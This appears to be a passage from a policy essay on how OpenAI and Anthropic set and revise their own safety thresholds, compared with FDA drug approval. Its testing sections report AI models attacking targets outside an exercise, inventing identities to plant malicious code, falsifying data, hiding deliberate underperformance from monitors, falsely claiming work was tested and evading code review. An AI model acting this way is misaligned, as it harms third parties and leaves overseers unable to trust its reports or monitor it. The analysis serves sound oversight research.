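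Whether OpenAI obeyed its own instruction to halt depends on how one reads it. OpenAI did not halt completely; it delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could argue that on 7 August it did not yet know Astra was Critical, or that its new security requirements were the standard the framework lacked. The framework did not require OpenAI to publish that standard, so outsiders could not check. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. Neither the announcement of 1 September nor the release report two days later mentions a new version.

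### Was Astra really Critical?

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. The automated tests alone would have been weak evidence for this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one from memory.

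OpenAI's staff had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to find new flaws and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

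Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used that finding to argue that its model had not met the threshold. Two targets are arguably not "many" systems, and an outside tester had found the model's limits on the kind of target the threshold describes. OpenAI declared the threshold met anyway, which shows that a developer judging its own model does not always choose the convenient reading, even when the wording allows it.

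### The standard OpenAI applied

In the 1 September announcement, OpenAI also wrote that the safeguards for a Critical cyber model must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing zero-day exploits for hardened systems or attacking such systems from start to finish. The safeguards must also deal with harmful actions the model takes on its own. For those, OpenAI wanted a very high standard of alignment (the model reliably does what its users and developers intend) and monitoring that could quickly detect and contain any failure.

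OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so the public learned the standard and the verdict on the same day. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The standard contained no numbers, and although OpenAI published many test results, it did not say what results would have prevented a release.

In one of those results, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts involving cybersecurity, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI chose unusually difficult prompts and tested the model without the product's filters, so the real risk should be much lower. Still, a reader cannot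 tell whether a score of 85% would have stopped the release, or whether the 91.5% was important to the decision.

The limits on access were probably a stronger safeguard than the model's refusals alone. In its ordinary form, Astra completed only 2.4% of test tasks that asked it to create a trial exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers, it completed 92%. OpenAI first gave the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers. Much of the protection therefore depends on how well OpenAI vets people and how well those people protect their accounts.

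### What the outside testers reported

Four private firms, which had more information about the safeguards than ordinary users have, tried to find jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as serious only if it got prohibited help from the model and left the model's hacking skill largely intact. OpenAI measured that skill with ExploitBench. None of the firms found a serious jailbreak. SecureBio, a nonprofit, reported that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

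The results on the model's own behavior were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some of these runs, it invented identities to win developers' trust and slip malicious code into their software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, sometimes correctly, so the institute could not tell how it would behave in a real one.

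Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's written reasoning identified the situation as a test in 41% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.

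That conclusion matters because OpenAI calls alignment its main protection against harmful actions by the model, with monitoring as a second layer, and it reported that monitoring had become less reliable. Astra was much better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI wrote that it probably could not reliably catch this kind of hidden underperformance.

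OpenAI's conclusions that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI research depend on the model having performed as well as it could. Deliberate underperformance is therefore a bigger problem for those conclusions than for Astra's strong cybersecurity results, which it cannot explain.

The testers' findings don't prove that releasing Astra was a mistake, and some evidence supports OpenAI's decision. The company's monitors worked far better when they covered a model's actions as well as its reasoning. They caught every attack in one hacking test, and Astra never escaped the fuller monitoring in another. Astra hid its poor performance because OpenAI had told it to, and the company's other tests suggested that Astra broke rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

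But none of the testers had to answer that question. The UK institute explicitly made no claim about how well Astra could be monitored overall. The Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, based on an internal report that the public saw only in summary. OpenAI's leadership made the decision.

OpenAI could have given the testers a bar to apply. For example, it could have announced on 7 August that it would not release Astra if outside experts, working for a stated number of hours, found even one jailbreak that produced a working attack on a hardened system. The four firms were already doing similar testing. If OpenAI had published a limit, anyone could have recognized their result as a pass, rather than seeing it as one item in a long report.

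Developers have reasons not to publish detailed standards early. A detailed standard can help attackers, and OpenAI could not have written the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in into a framework in 2025. Anthropic has found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models become too rigid. These reasons better explain why the Critical standard was blank in 2025 than why OpenAI published it only together with its verdict.

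The Astra decision also did not make OpenAI's threshold clear. On 22 September OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and used automated tests to rule out Critical cyber ability in both. On one set of recently discovered flaws, GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time and Luna never did, compared with 31.5% for Astra. OpenAI has not said what score between 5.5% and 31.5% would have changed its conclusion.

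## What has gone wrong with self-set bars?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it again in August 2026. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log that gives a reason for most of its changes, so outsiders know more about its lapses than about its competitors', though it has not necessarily had more of them. The table draws on the log and on OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

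| Date | Framework | Main changes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Replaced tests named in advance with a general case that a model is well below each threshold; full testing every six months instead of three | The best tests change too often, and the shorter interval led to rushed work |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; split the AI-research threshold in two | To clarify when stronger safeguards are due |
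| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Removed persuasion; cut four risk levels to two; added the clause on rivals | To focus on the risks that matter most |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excluded more insiders from a security standard | They add little to the risks in question |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Dropped an implied promise to pause; replaced the AI-research thresholds; introduced Risk Reports | One company cannot keep risk low alone |
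| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Defined a doubling of AI progress more exactly | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and approve reviewers | None in the log |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons | To track the danger better |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revised the AI-research threshold again; required at least 200 employees, instead of all cleared staff, to see unredacted Risk Reports | The threshold was hard to put into practice; the company was growing |

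An outside body could set these bars instead, but it couldn't measure a danger well either if nobody yet can. So it matters whether a failure happened because the developer set its own bar or because the measurements are immature.

### Changes made shortly before a ruling

Anthropic's stricter tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), includes a security standard meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the files that hold what the model learned in training. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It then narrowed the promise to "basic insider risk" and excluded, as a "sophisticated" risk, anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

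Anthropic logged this change as a minor revision, although it excluded the employees best placed to steal a model. The company reasoned that ASL-3 was meant to stop large numbers of amateurs from getting help with weapons. It argued that they were more likely to get that help through a jailbreak that worked on every topic than through a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is fair for a thief who keeps the weights but weaker for one who publishes them, because a single theft could then give many people a model without safeguards.

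Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has described confusion inside the company about this standard. Some staff thought it required Anthropic to prevent even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it had never covered such employees. The revision resolved this ambiguity by adopting the interpretation that was easier to meet.

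Under the policy, Anthropic had to restrict a model if the company could not meet the standard or find equally strong interim measures. The dates alone don't show that this requirement influenced the revision. But Anthropic was in a position to know how good its security was when it decided what standard to require. By contrast, when Pfizer postponed its first analysis in 2020, the staff who changed the plan did not know the results, and the FDA had to agree to the change.

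Deciding which thieves to guard against is a policy choice, so measurement played no part in the insider change. The weakness was that Anthropic set the bar itself. An outside body might well have accepted its argument, but Anthropic would have had to persuade someone with the power to refuse.

Anthropic's revision of 26 May 2026 is harder to judge because it raised the ability a model needs to cross the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons but lowered the harm required. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the new text, the model must "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, but the harm need only be "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19.

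Two weeks later Anthropic released a new model as Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 for everyone. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to the capability condition it had just replaced. Whether the model would have crossed the old threshold depends on whether those attackers' weapons could have done far more damage than COVID-19.

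One exercise shows why the ruling was difficult. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the six teams included experts in plant disease. Two of the other three beat every expert team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This is the result one would expect if the model had cancelled out the experts' advantage, but six teams are too few to prove that it did.

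Anthropic explained the revision briefly, saying that the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind. This is plausible, since "significantly help" could describe almost any good scientific assistant, while replacing a world-leading specialist is more definite. Much of the difficulty is in measurement, and a regulator would have faced it too. Self-setting added another problem, because the company that chose the new wording also ruled on a borderline case two weeks later.

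The ruling made little difference to the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic largely took the steps it had planned for a model above the threshold, adding programs called classifiers that screen requests and block those about advanced biology. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad.

The ruling mattered more for the risk of theft, because Anthropic recommends stronger security for models above the threshold. Anthropic conceded that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, though it did not think such states were making this a priority. If Anthropic had ruled that the model crossed the threshold, its security would probably have openly fallen short of its own recommendation.

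### A threshold that became hard to rule out

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model able to do the whole job of a junior researcher who worked remotely for the company. Anthropic could rule this out by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model could do those tasks, this shortcut no longer worked, and staff had to judge whether it could do the whole job.

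On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It supplemented those assessments with a published report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. A few months earlier, it had promised such reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

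Immature measurement caused most of this problem. No accepted test shows whether a model can replace a junior researcher, and a government agency would have had to rely on much the same evidence. For Mythos 5, that evidence included incidents from the model's use inside the company. In one, the model stated that it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These incidents are good reasons to doubt that it could replace an engineer, but careful readers could weigh them differently.

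The policy then in force guarded against such doubt by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, or else treat it as having crossed. This put the burden of proof on the developer, much as the FDA puts it on a vaccine maker, but Anthropic's own executives decided whether the company had met it. Karnofsky has written of enormous pressure to find that models lacked the abilities in the highest thresholds, because the opposite finding could have forced the company to stop or slow down. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. His account is still the best evidence that self-judging can distort a vague test, because he worked at the company and was defending it.

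Two weeks after the February statement, version 3.0 removed the threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic merged it with a higher one and kept the higher level. It also dropped its promise that, once a model reached the lower level, it would make a full case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic also points to a new threshold, for widely trusted models that could carry out sabotage, as a successor. It calls this threshold "similar in spirit" to the old one and believes several past models already meet it. The new policy therefore covers some models earlier than the old one did, but Anthropic's only firm commitment for those models is to report on the risk.

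Anthropic also changed the default for doubtful cases. A doubtful case used to count as crossing the AI-research threshold. From April 2026, Anthropic counts the threshold as met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, so a doubtful case no longer counts.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also required attempts to break the model's protections, but in a footnote Anthropic declined to fix how many hours or how much access the attackers should have, or what result would count as a failure. Anthropic explained that the right limit depends on other defences, such as how fast it can detect and repair a jailbreak. That is true, but it could have set a limit for the defences it had at the time.

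### Promises that depend on competitors

Before version 3.0, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. The February rewrite removed that language. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would be dangerous if less careful developers carried on. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

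The promise was never absolute. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor were about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Until the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lacked them, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

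Karnofsky argues in defence that the old commitments were badly designed. He never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal of such policies, though he accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of having promised one. The company's leaders thought that models might reach its highest thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thinks that protecting those models from state-backed thieves on that schedule would have meant either pausing development, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect was similar.

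Karnofsky also describes a long period in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but can't convince others that it is dangerous. A company that paused then would look alarmist and help its competitors. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, because staff will work hard to reach them and have less reason to play down a risk. Version 3.0 therefore has a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them.

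The argument about distorted judgement is strong, but it supports more than one remedy. If harsh consequences tempt a company to misjudge its own model, the company can soften the consequences or have somebody else judge the model. Anthropic softened the consequences. But Karnofsky writes that leaving safety to the companies is not enough, and that the rules he would want governments to enforce resemble the FDA's, with developers free to choose how they argue that the risk is low.

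Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could either keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, because using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally, and noted that no existing safeguard became weaker.

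They still thought the rewrite made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" and could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also argued that a company that blames a lack of coordination should push harder for regulation.

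OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases drew sharper criticism in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who thought "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and the critic Gary Marcus, who took the clause to mean that competition governs OpenAI's decisions. The clause is only a permission, and Anthropic had included much the same exception in a footnote since the previous October.

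Goldman and Kahn also report that OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, but would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards. The difference is smaller than it sounds because, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the old framework also let OpenAI use safeguards to bring a model's risk down to medium, though it did not spell out how.

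Better measurement would help, since a company with convincing evidence of danger could more easily get others to stop. But the main cause is that companies set their own bars, and good faith can't fix that because a company can bind only itself. In 2020 Pfizer and Moderna faced the same 50% minimum, so neither had to fear that the other would win by meeting a lower one.

### Dangers that drop off the list

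In its first framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. It would have rated a model Critical if the model could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own natural interest. In April 2025 the company removed the category. It now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo, and it decided that persuasion did not qualify. It deals with persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

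Critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn called this change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than a weapons attack. thezvi objected to the test of whether a harm can be undone. People persuaded by a model may not want to undo its effects, so a harm that looks reversible might last.

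The lack of mature tests explains part of the decision, but the same revision created "research categories" for dangers that OpenAI could not yet measure well. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons there, along with models that deliberately underperform. It could have put persuasion there too and kept working on tests, but it chose not to, under criteria it had written itself. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their models got closer to posing them.

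Anthropic did something similar with less explanation. GovAI noticed that version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework no longer mentioned nuclear or radiological weapons, or cyber operations, and gave no reason. Cyber operations had never had a formal threshold, but the company had promised to keep assessing them. It still works on them in practice. The system card for Mythos 5 has a long chapter on cyberattacks, and Fable 5 has classifiers to block them. A company can therefore keep working on a danger after removing it from its framework, but outsiders then have no published threshold for judging that work.

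Organizations can more easily drop a bar quietly when they set it themselves, but an outside body can do it too. The FDA removed the 50% minimum in 2023 without explaining why in its statistical guidance.

### Results that don't compare

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it differently. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress. In its example, if computing power and software efficiency each normally triple in a year, models improve by a factor of nine (3 × 3). At double the pace, they would improve by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year. OpenAI has two tests for a Critical model. One, as thezvi quotes it, is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The other is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

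If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic would cross its threshold, but OpenAI would not reach Critical unless it also had the superhuman agent. OpenAI's High threshold is lower but is defined differently, as an effect equal to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra below High for AI research, and in November Anthropic told securities regulators that it had met its own threshold. Nobody can tell from those two statements which company had automated more of its research.

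Companies' bars are more alike in biology. A brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a consensus that the important question is whether a model gives people without expertise significantly more help in creating biological threats than the other resources they could use. Even so, OpenAI sets fixed score thresholds for some of its tests, while Anthropic relies more on experts' judgement, so two companies could judge the same model differently under nearly the same wording.

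Frequent changes to the thresholds also make it hard to compare a company's results over time. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 against the junior-researcher threshold in February and Mythos 5 against the doubling-of-progress threshold in June. It found that neither model met its threshold, but because the thresholds differed, those findings don't show whether the margin had shrunk. Most of these differences arise because each company writes its own definitions. A single outside body could give every company the same definition, as the FDA did when it recommended a standard list of symptoms, though Pfizer and Moderna still chose different main measures.

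### Findings that people discount

A developer that judges the safety of its own model has an obvious interest in the result. People may also disbelieve its warnings. In June 2026 the blogger cremieux argued in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that people who misunderstand a specialized field should have no say in how governments regulate it. The post used an essay on AI policy by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as its example. One hostile post is weak evidence of what the public thinks, and the passage on Amodei's essay concerns drug development, not the company's test results. But it shows how a critic can dismiss a warning by attacking the person who gives it, which is easier when no independent body has confirmed the warning.

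There is better evidence on the reassuring findings. Anthropic again ruled, "with some uncertainty", that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, did not cross the novel-weapons threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees with that conclusion on the public evidence. It also finds that the ruling depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of this evidence, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to assess for other dangers. Readers had more reason to believe Anthropic's ruling on AI research, because METR had tested Mythos 5 and reached a consistent conclusion.

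Both causes contribute here. If the biological tests gave a clear number, it would matter less who ran them. As long as they depend on expert opinion, readers have to trust whoever chose the experts. GovAI reports that some people had already lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the February rewrite.

### Where self-set bars have held

Anthropic loosened its policy on 14 May 2025, but later that month the same policy led it to a burdensome decision. The company could not show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons, though it had not established that the model was above the threshold either. Its own rule required it to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, so it activated ASL-3. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's description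 of this as "a precautionary and provisional action".

ASL-3 was burdensome. Anthropic expected the security standard alone to need roughly 5–10% of its employees. The classifiers ran inside its products and sometimes blocked harmless requests, and staff had to handle complaints and decide which customers deserved exemptions. Anthropic took on this work because of a commitment it had written itself. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

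Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on these topics. Many departments had to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. The narrower rule on insiders made the standard easier to meet than the earlier text implied, but most of the effort was still required.

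In June 2026, Anthropic restricted Fable 5's biology even though it had ruled that the threshold had not been crossed. OpenAI declared Astra Critical when the wording gave it room not to. These decisions are to the companies' credit, but they mean that the written thresholds did not determine what the companies did. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* discusses both of Anthropic's decisions and proposes a remedy that a developer could adopt without a regulator. The company would set several warning levels in advance, each tied to partial evidence of danger, so that it had less room to reason its way to a convenient answer after seeing the results.

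Developers also know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic ran many of its weapons tests on a version of Mythos 5 that ordinary users never see, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Because its engineers were using the model every day, Anthropic also learned that the model made false claims about its own work. An outside body that wrote a threshold for automated research without this kind of knowledge might easily choose a test that models would first pass long before or long after they became dangerous.

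In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, so they could have understated its abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in technique, and it responded to the late tests by doubling the permitted interval between tests to six months. The longer interval may well have helped staff who had been rushing to test better, but no outsider had to approve it.

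Self-set bars are quick to fix. In February 2026 Anthropic set its new AI-research threshold at two years of progress in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in what AI can do or more productive researchers, and 37 days later the company clarified that it meant faster progress in what AI can do. Regulators can sometimes move about as quickly, as when the FDA reversed its policy on antibody tests after seven weeks. But the FDA was responding to a market full of bad tests, while Anthropic needed only comments from careful readers.

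## Why would an outside judge make a difference?

Companies that judge their own models are not always lenient, as Anthropic's caution over Fable 5 and OpenAI's over Astra showed. Economists and statisticians have worked out when self-judging should lead to worse decisions, mostly using the FDA as their example. In some of their calculations, the solution is only a standard that nobody can change once the results are in, which a developer could in principle set without an outside judge.

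### Picking the test afterwards

Suppose a model is dangerous, but each of five independent safety tests has a 5% chance of missing the danger and passing the model. If the developer must name one test in advance, the chance of a false pass is 5%. If it can run all five and then report whichever one the model passed, the chance of at least one false pass is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 1 − 0.774 = 0.226, or about 23%

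With 20 tests to choose from, the chance would be 64%. This can happen without anyone faking a result, if staff decide after seeing the scores that the tests the model failed were badly designed. They may even be right about some of them. The 23% figure assumes that the tests are independent. Tests that share a weakness tend to miss the same danger, so the true figure would usually be between 5% and 23%.

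A developer could reduce the risk by making each test harder to pass. If each had a 1% false-pass rate, the chance of at least one false pass in five would be 4.9%. Requiring the model to pass all five of the original tests would cut the chance to about 3 in 10 million, but it would also hold back many safe models. If a safe model passes each test 90% of the time, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance both the pass mark for each test and how to combine the results.

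In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus argue that how much stricter each test should be depends on what an extra test costs. If extra tests add nothing to the cost of the research, a full correction for multiple testing is appropriate. If costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, no correction is needed, because the expense discourages people from running more tests in the hope that one succeeds by chance. A second vaccine trial costs about as much as the first, but one more automated test on a finished AI model is cheap. AI developers are therefore close to the first case, where the correction matters most.

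A standard can provide this protection even when a company sets it for itself. Pfizer wrote its own trial protocol, including the limits for success, before it had any results. An AI developer could likewise publish its tests, pass marks and rule for combining them before testing a model. But the developer can also rewrite them, as Anthropic has done with several of its thresholds. An outsider could help by keeping a dated copy, even with no power to decide.

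Judges can also do harm by changing how much evidence they require. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and an evaluator that decides whether to approve the product. Both see the results as they come in. An evaluator that can always ask for more data tends to ask for too much, because the company pays. The company foresees this and gives up early on some products that deserved more research. If the evaluator commits to a standard of evidence at the start, its best choice is a lower standard than it would otherwise insist on. The company then continues for longer after a disappointing result, and both sides are better off.

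Henry and Ottaviani suggest that the FDA has worked roughly this way since 1962, when Congress strengthened its powers after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada. Drug companies seem to like the arrangement. A post on a statistics blog, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), argues that they want the FDA's guidance because trials are expensive and slow, so they especially want predictability.

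### Who bears the harm

A developer can fix a bar in advance and still put it in the wrong place. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B, and that there is a probability p of a disaster that costs H. Society gains on average if B is greater than p × H, so it should release the model when:

p < B ÷ H

A developer that gets the whole benefit but bears only a share s of the harm will release it when:

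p < B ÷ (s × H)

If the benefit B is 1, the harm H is 1,000 and the developer's share of the harm s is 0.1, society should accept a risk of up to 0.1%, but the developer will accept up to 1%. At a risk of 0.5%, the average harm is 5, five times the benefit. The developer goes ahead because it counts only a tenth of that harm, or 0.5. It could write down its 1% limit before testing, publish it and follow it exactly, and the limit would still be ten times higher than society should accept. This argument is about who sets the limit and who applies it.

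Real developers don't get the whole benefit, because customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. If the developer gets a share b of the benefit, its limit becomes (b × B) ÷ (s × H). With b and s both at 10%, the limit is 0.1%, the same as society's. If b were smaller, the developer would be too cautious. The argument for an outside bar therefore works only if the developer's share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. That is most plausible for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

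The same limit weakens liability, the main alternative to an outside bar. In theory, a law that made developers pay for all the harm they cause would raise s to 1 and leave the decision with them. But if a developer with assets of 100 causes harm of 1,000, a court can collect only a tenth of the damages, and s is 0.1 again. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed injurers who cannot pay in full, and Shavell (2005) explains that they engage in the harmful activity too often and take too little care. Chen and colleagues, who studied AI products, also conclude that extreme risks make full liability impractical and that regulations limiting those risks can work better.

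Insurance could cover part of the gap, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. Their objection to liability would apply even to a developer that could pay for everything, because in their model developers are more optimistic than society about the harm. Suppose society puts the risk of a harm worth 1,000 at 0.5% and the developer puts it at 0.05%. Under full liability the developer expects to pay 0.5, which is less than its benefit of 1, so it releases an AI model that society expects to do harm worth 5.

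A tax on expected harm could correct for this optimism if the regulator knew what the developer believed. But a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the best policy is approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. They describe Anthropic's restricted release of a Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as this kind of trial, though Anthropic chose it voluntarily. In an earlier version under the same title, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) instead recommended mandatory testing combined with liability, which worked when testing was cheap, even if developers could not pay for all the harm.

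This result depends on who is right about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator in their model shares, so they always treat a developer's greater optimism as an error. In practice, the regulator could be wrong. OpenAI's ruling on Astra also showed that developers aren't always the optimists.

### Cheap tests and large rewards

A bar also influences which products companies put forward. A company that knows its product is worthless still gains on average by seeking approval if:

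false-pass rate × reward > cost of testing

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give an example in which a trial costs $10 million and wrongly passes a worthless drug 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a worthless drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average, so it applies. Suppose there are 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time. Then one worthless drug is approved for every 0.8 effective ones, and 56% of approved drugs don't work. Cutting the false-pass rate to 0.5% would make testing worthless drugs unprofitable again, so their makers would stop applying.

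The highest false-pass rate that still deters a company from testing a worthless product is therefore the cost of testing divided by the reward for passing. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) derived this rule and put the rate at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) gives the figures behind that estimate, $119.2 million in trial costs and $802 million in profit. Drugs in the top tenth sell 5.5 times as much as the average, which lowers the rate for them to 2.7%.

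This reasoning helps explain why regulators ask for so much evidence. A regulator that only had to choose between an old and a new treatment could pick whichever did better in the trial, however small the difference. A new drug that was no better than the old one would then pass half the time. Tetenov (2014) argues in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* that the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited, so a test that lenient would attract huge numbers of them. On this view, much of the benefit of a strict test comes from making bad products not worth testing.

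For that to work, companies must know the bar before they pay for a trial, which is a reason to set it early and publish it. The bar's false-pass rate must also be measurable, because an unknown rate can't be compared with anything. Finally, someone other than the applicant must apply the bar, because a company that judges its own product can pass a worthless one as often as it likes.

Bates and colleagues calculated what a company could expect to gain or lose by submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total.

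| Rule | False-pass rate | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both successful | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter pass mark | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | +$450 million |
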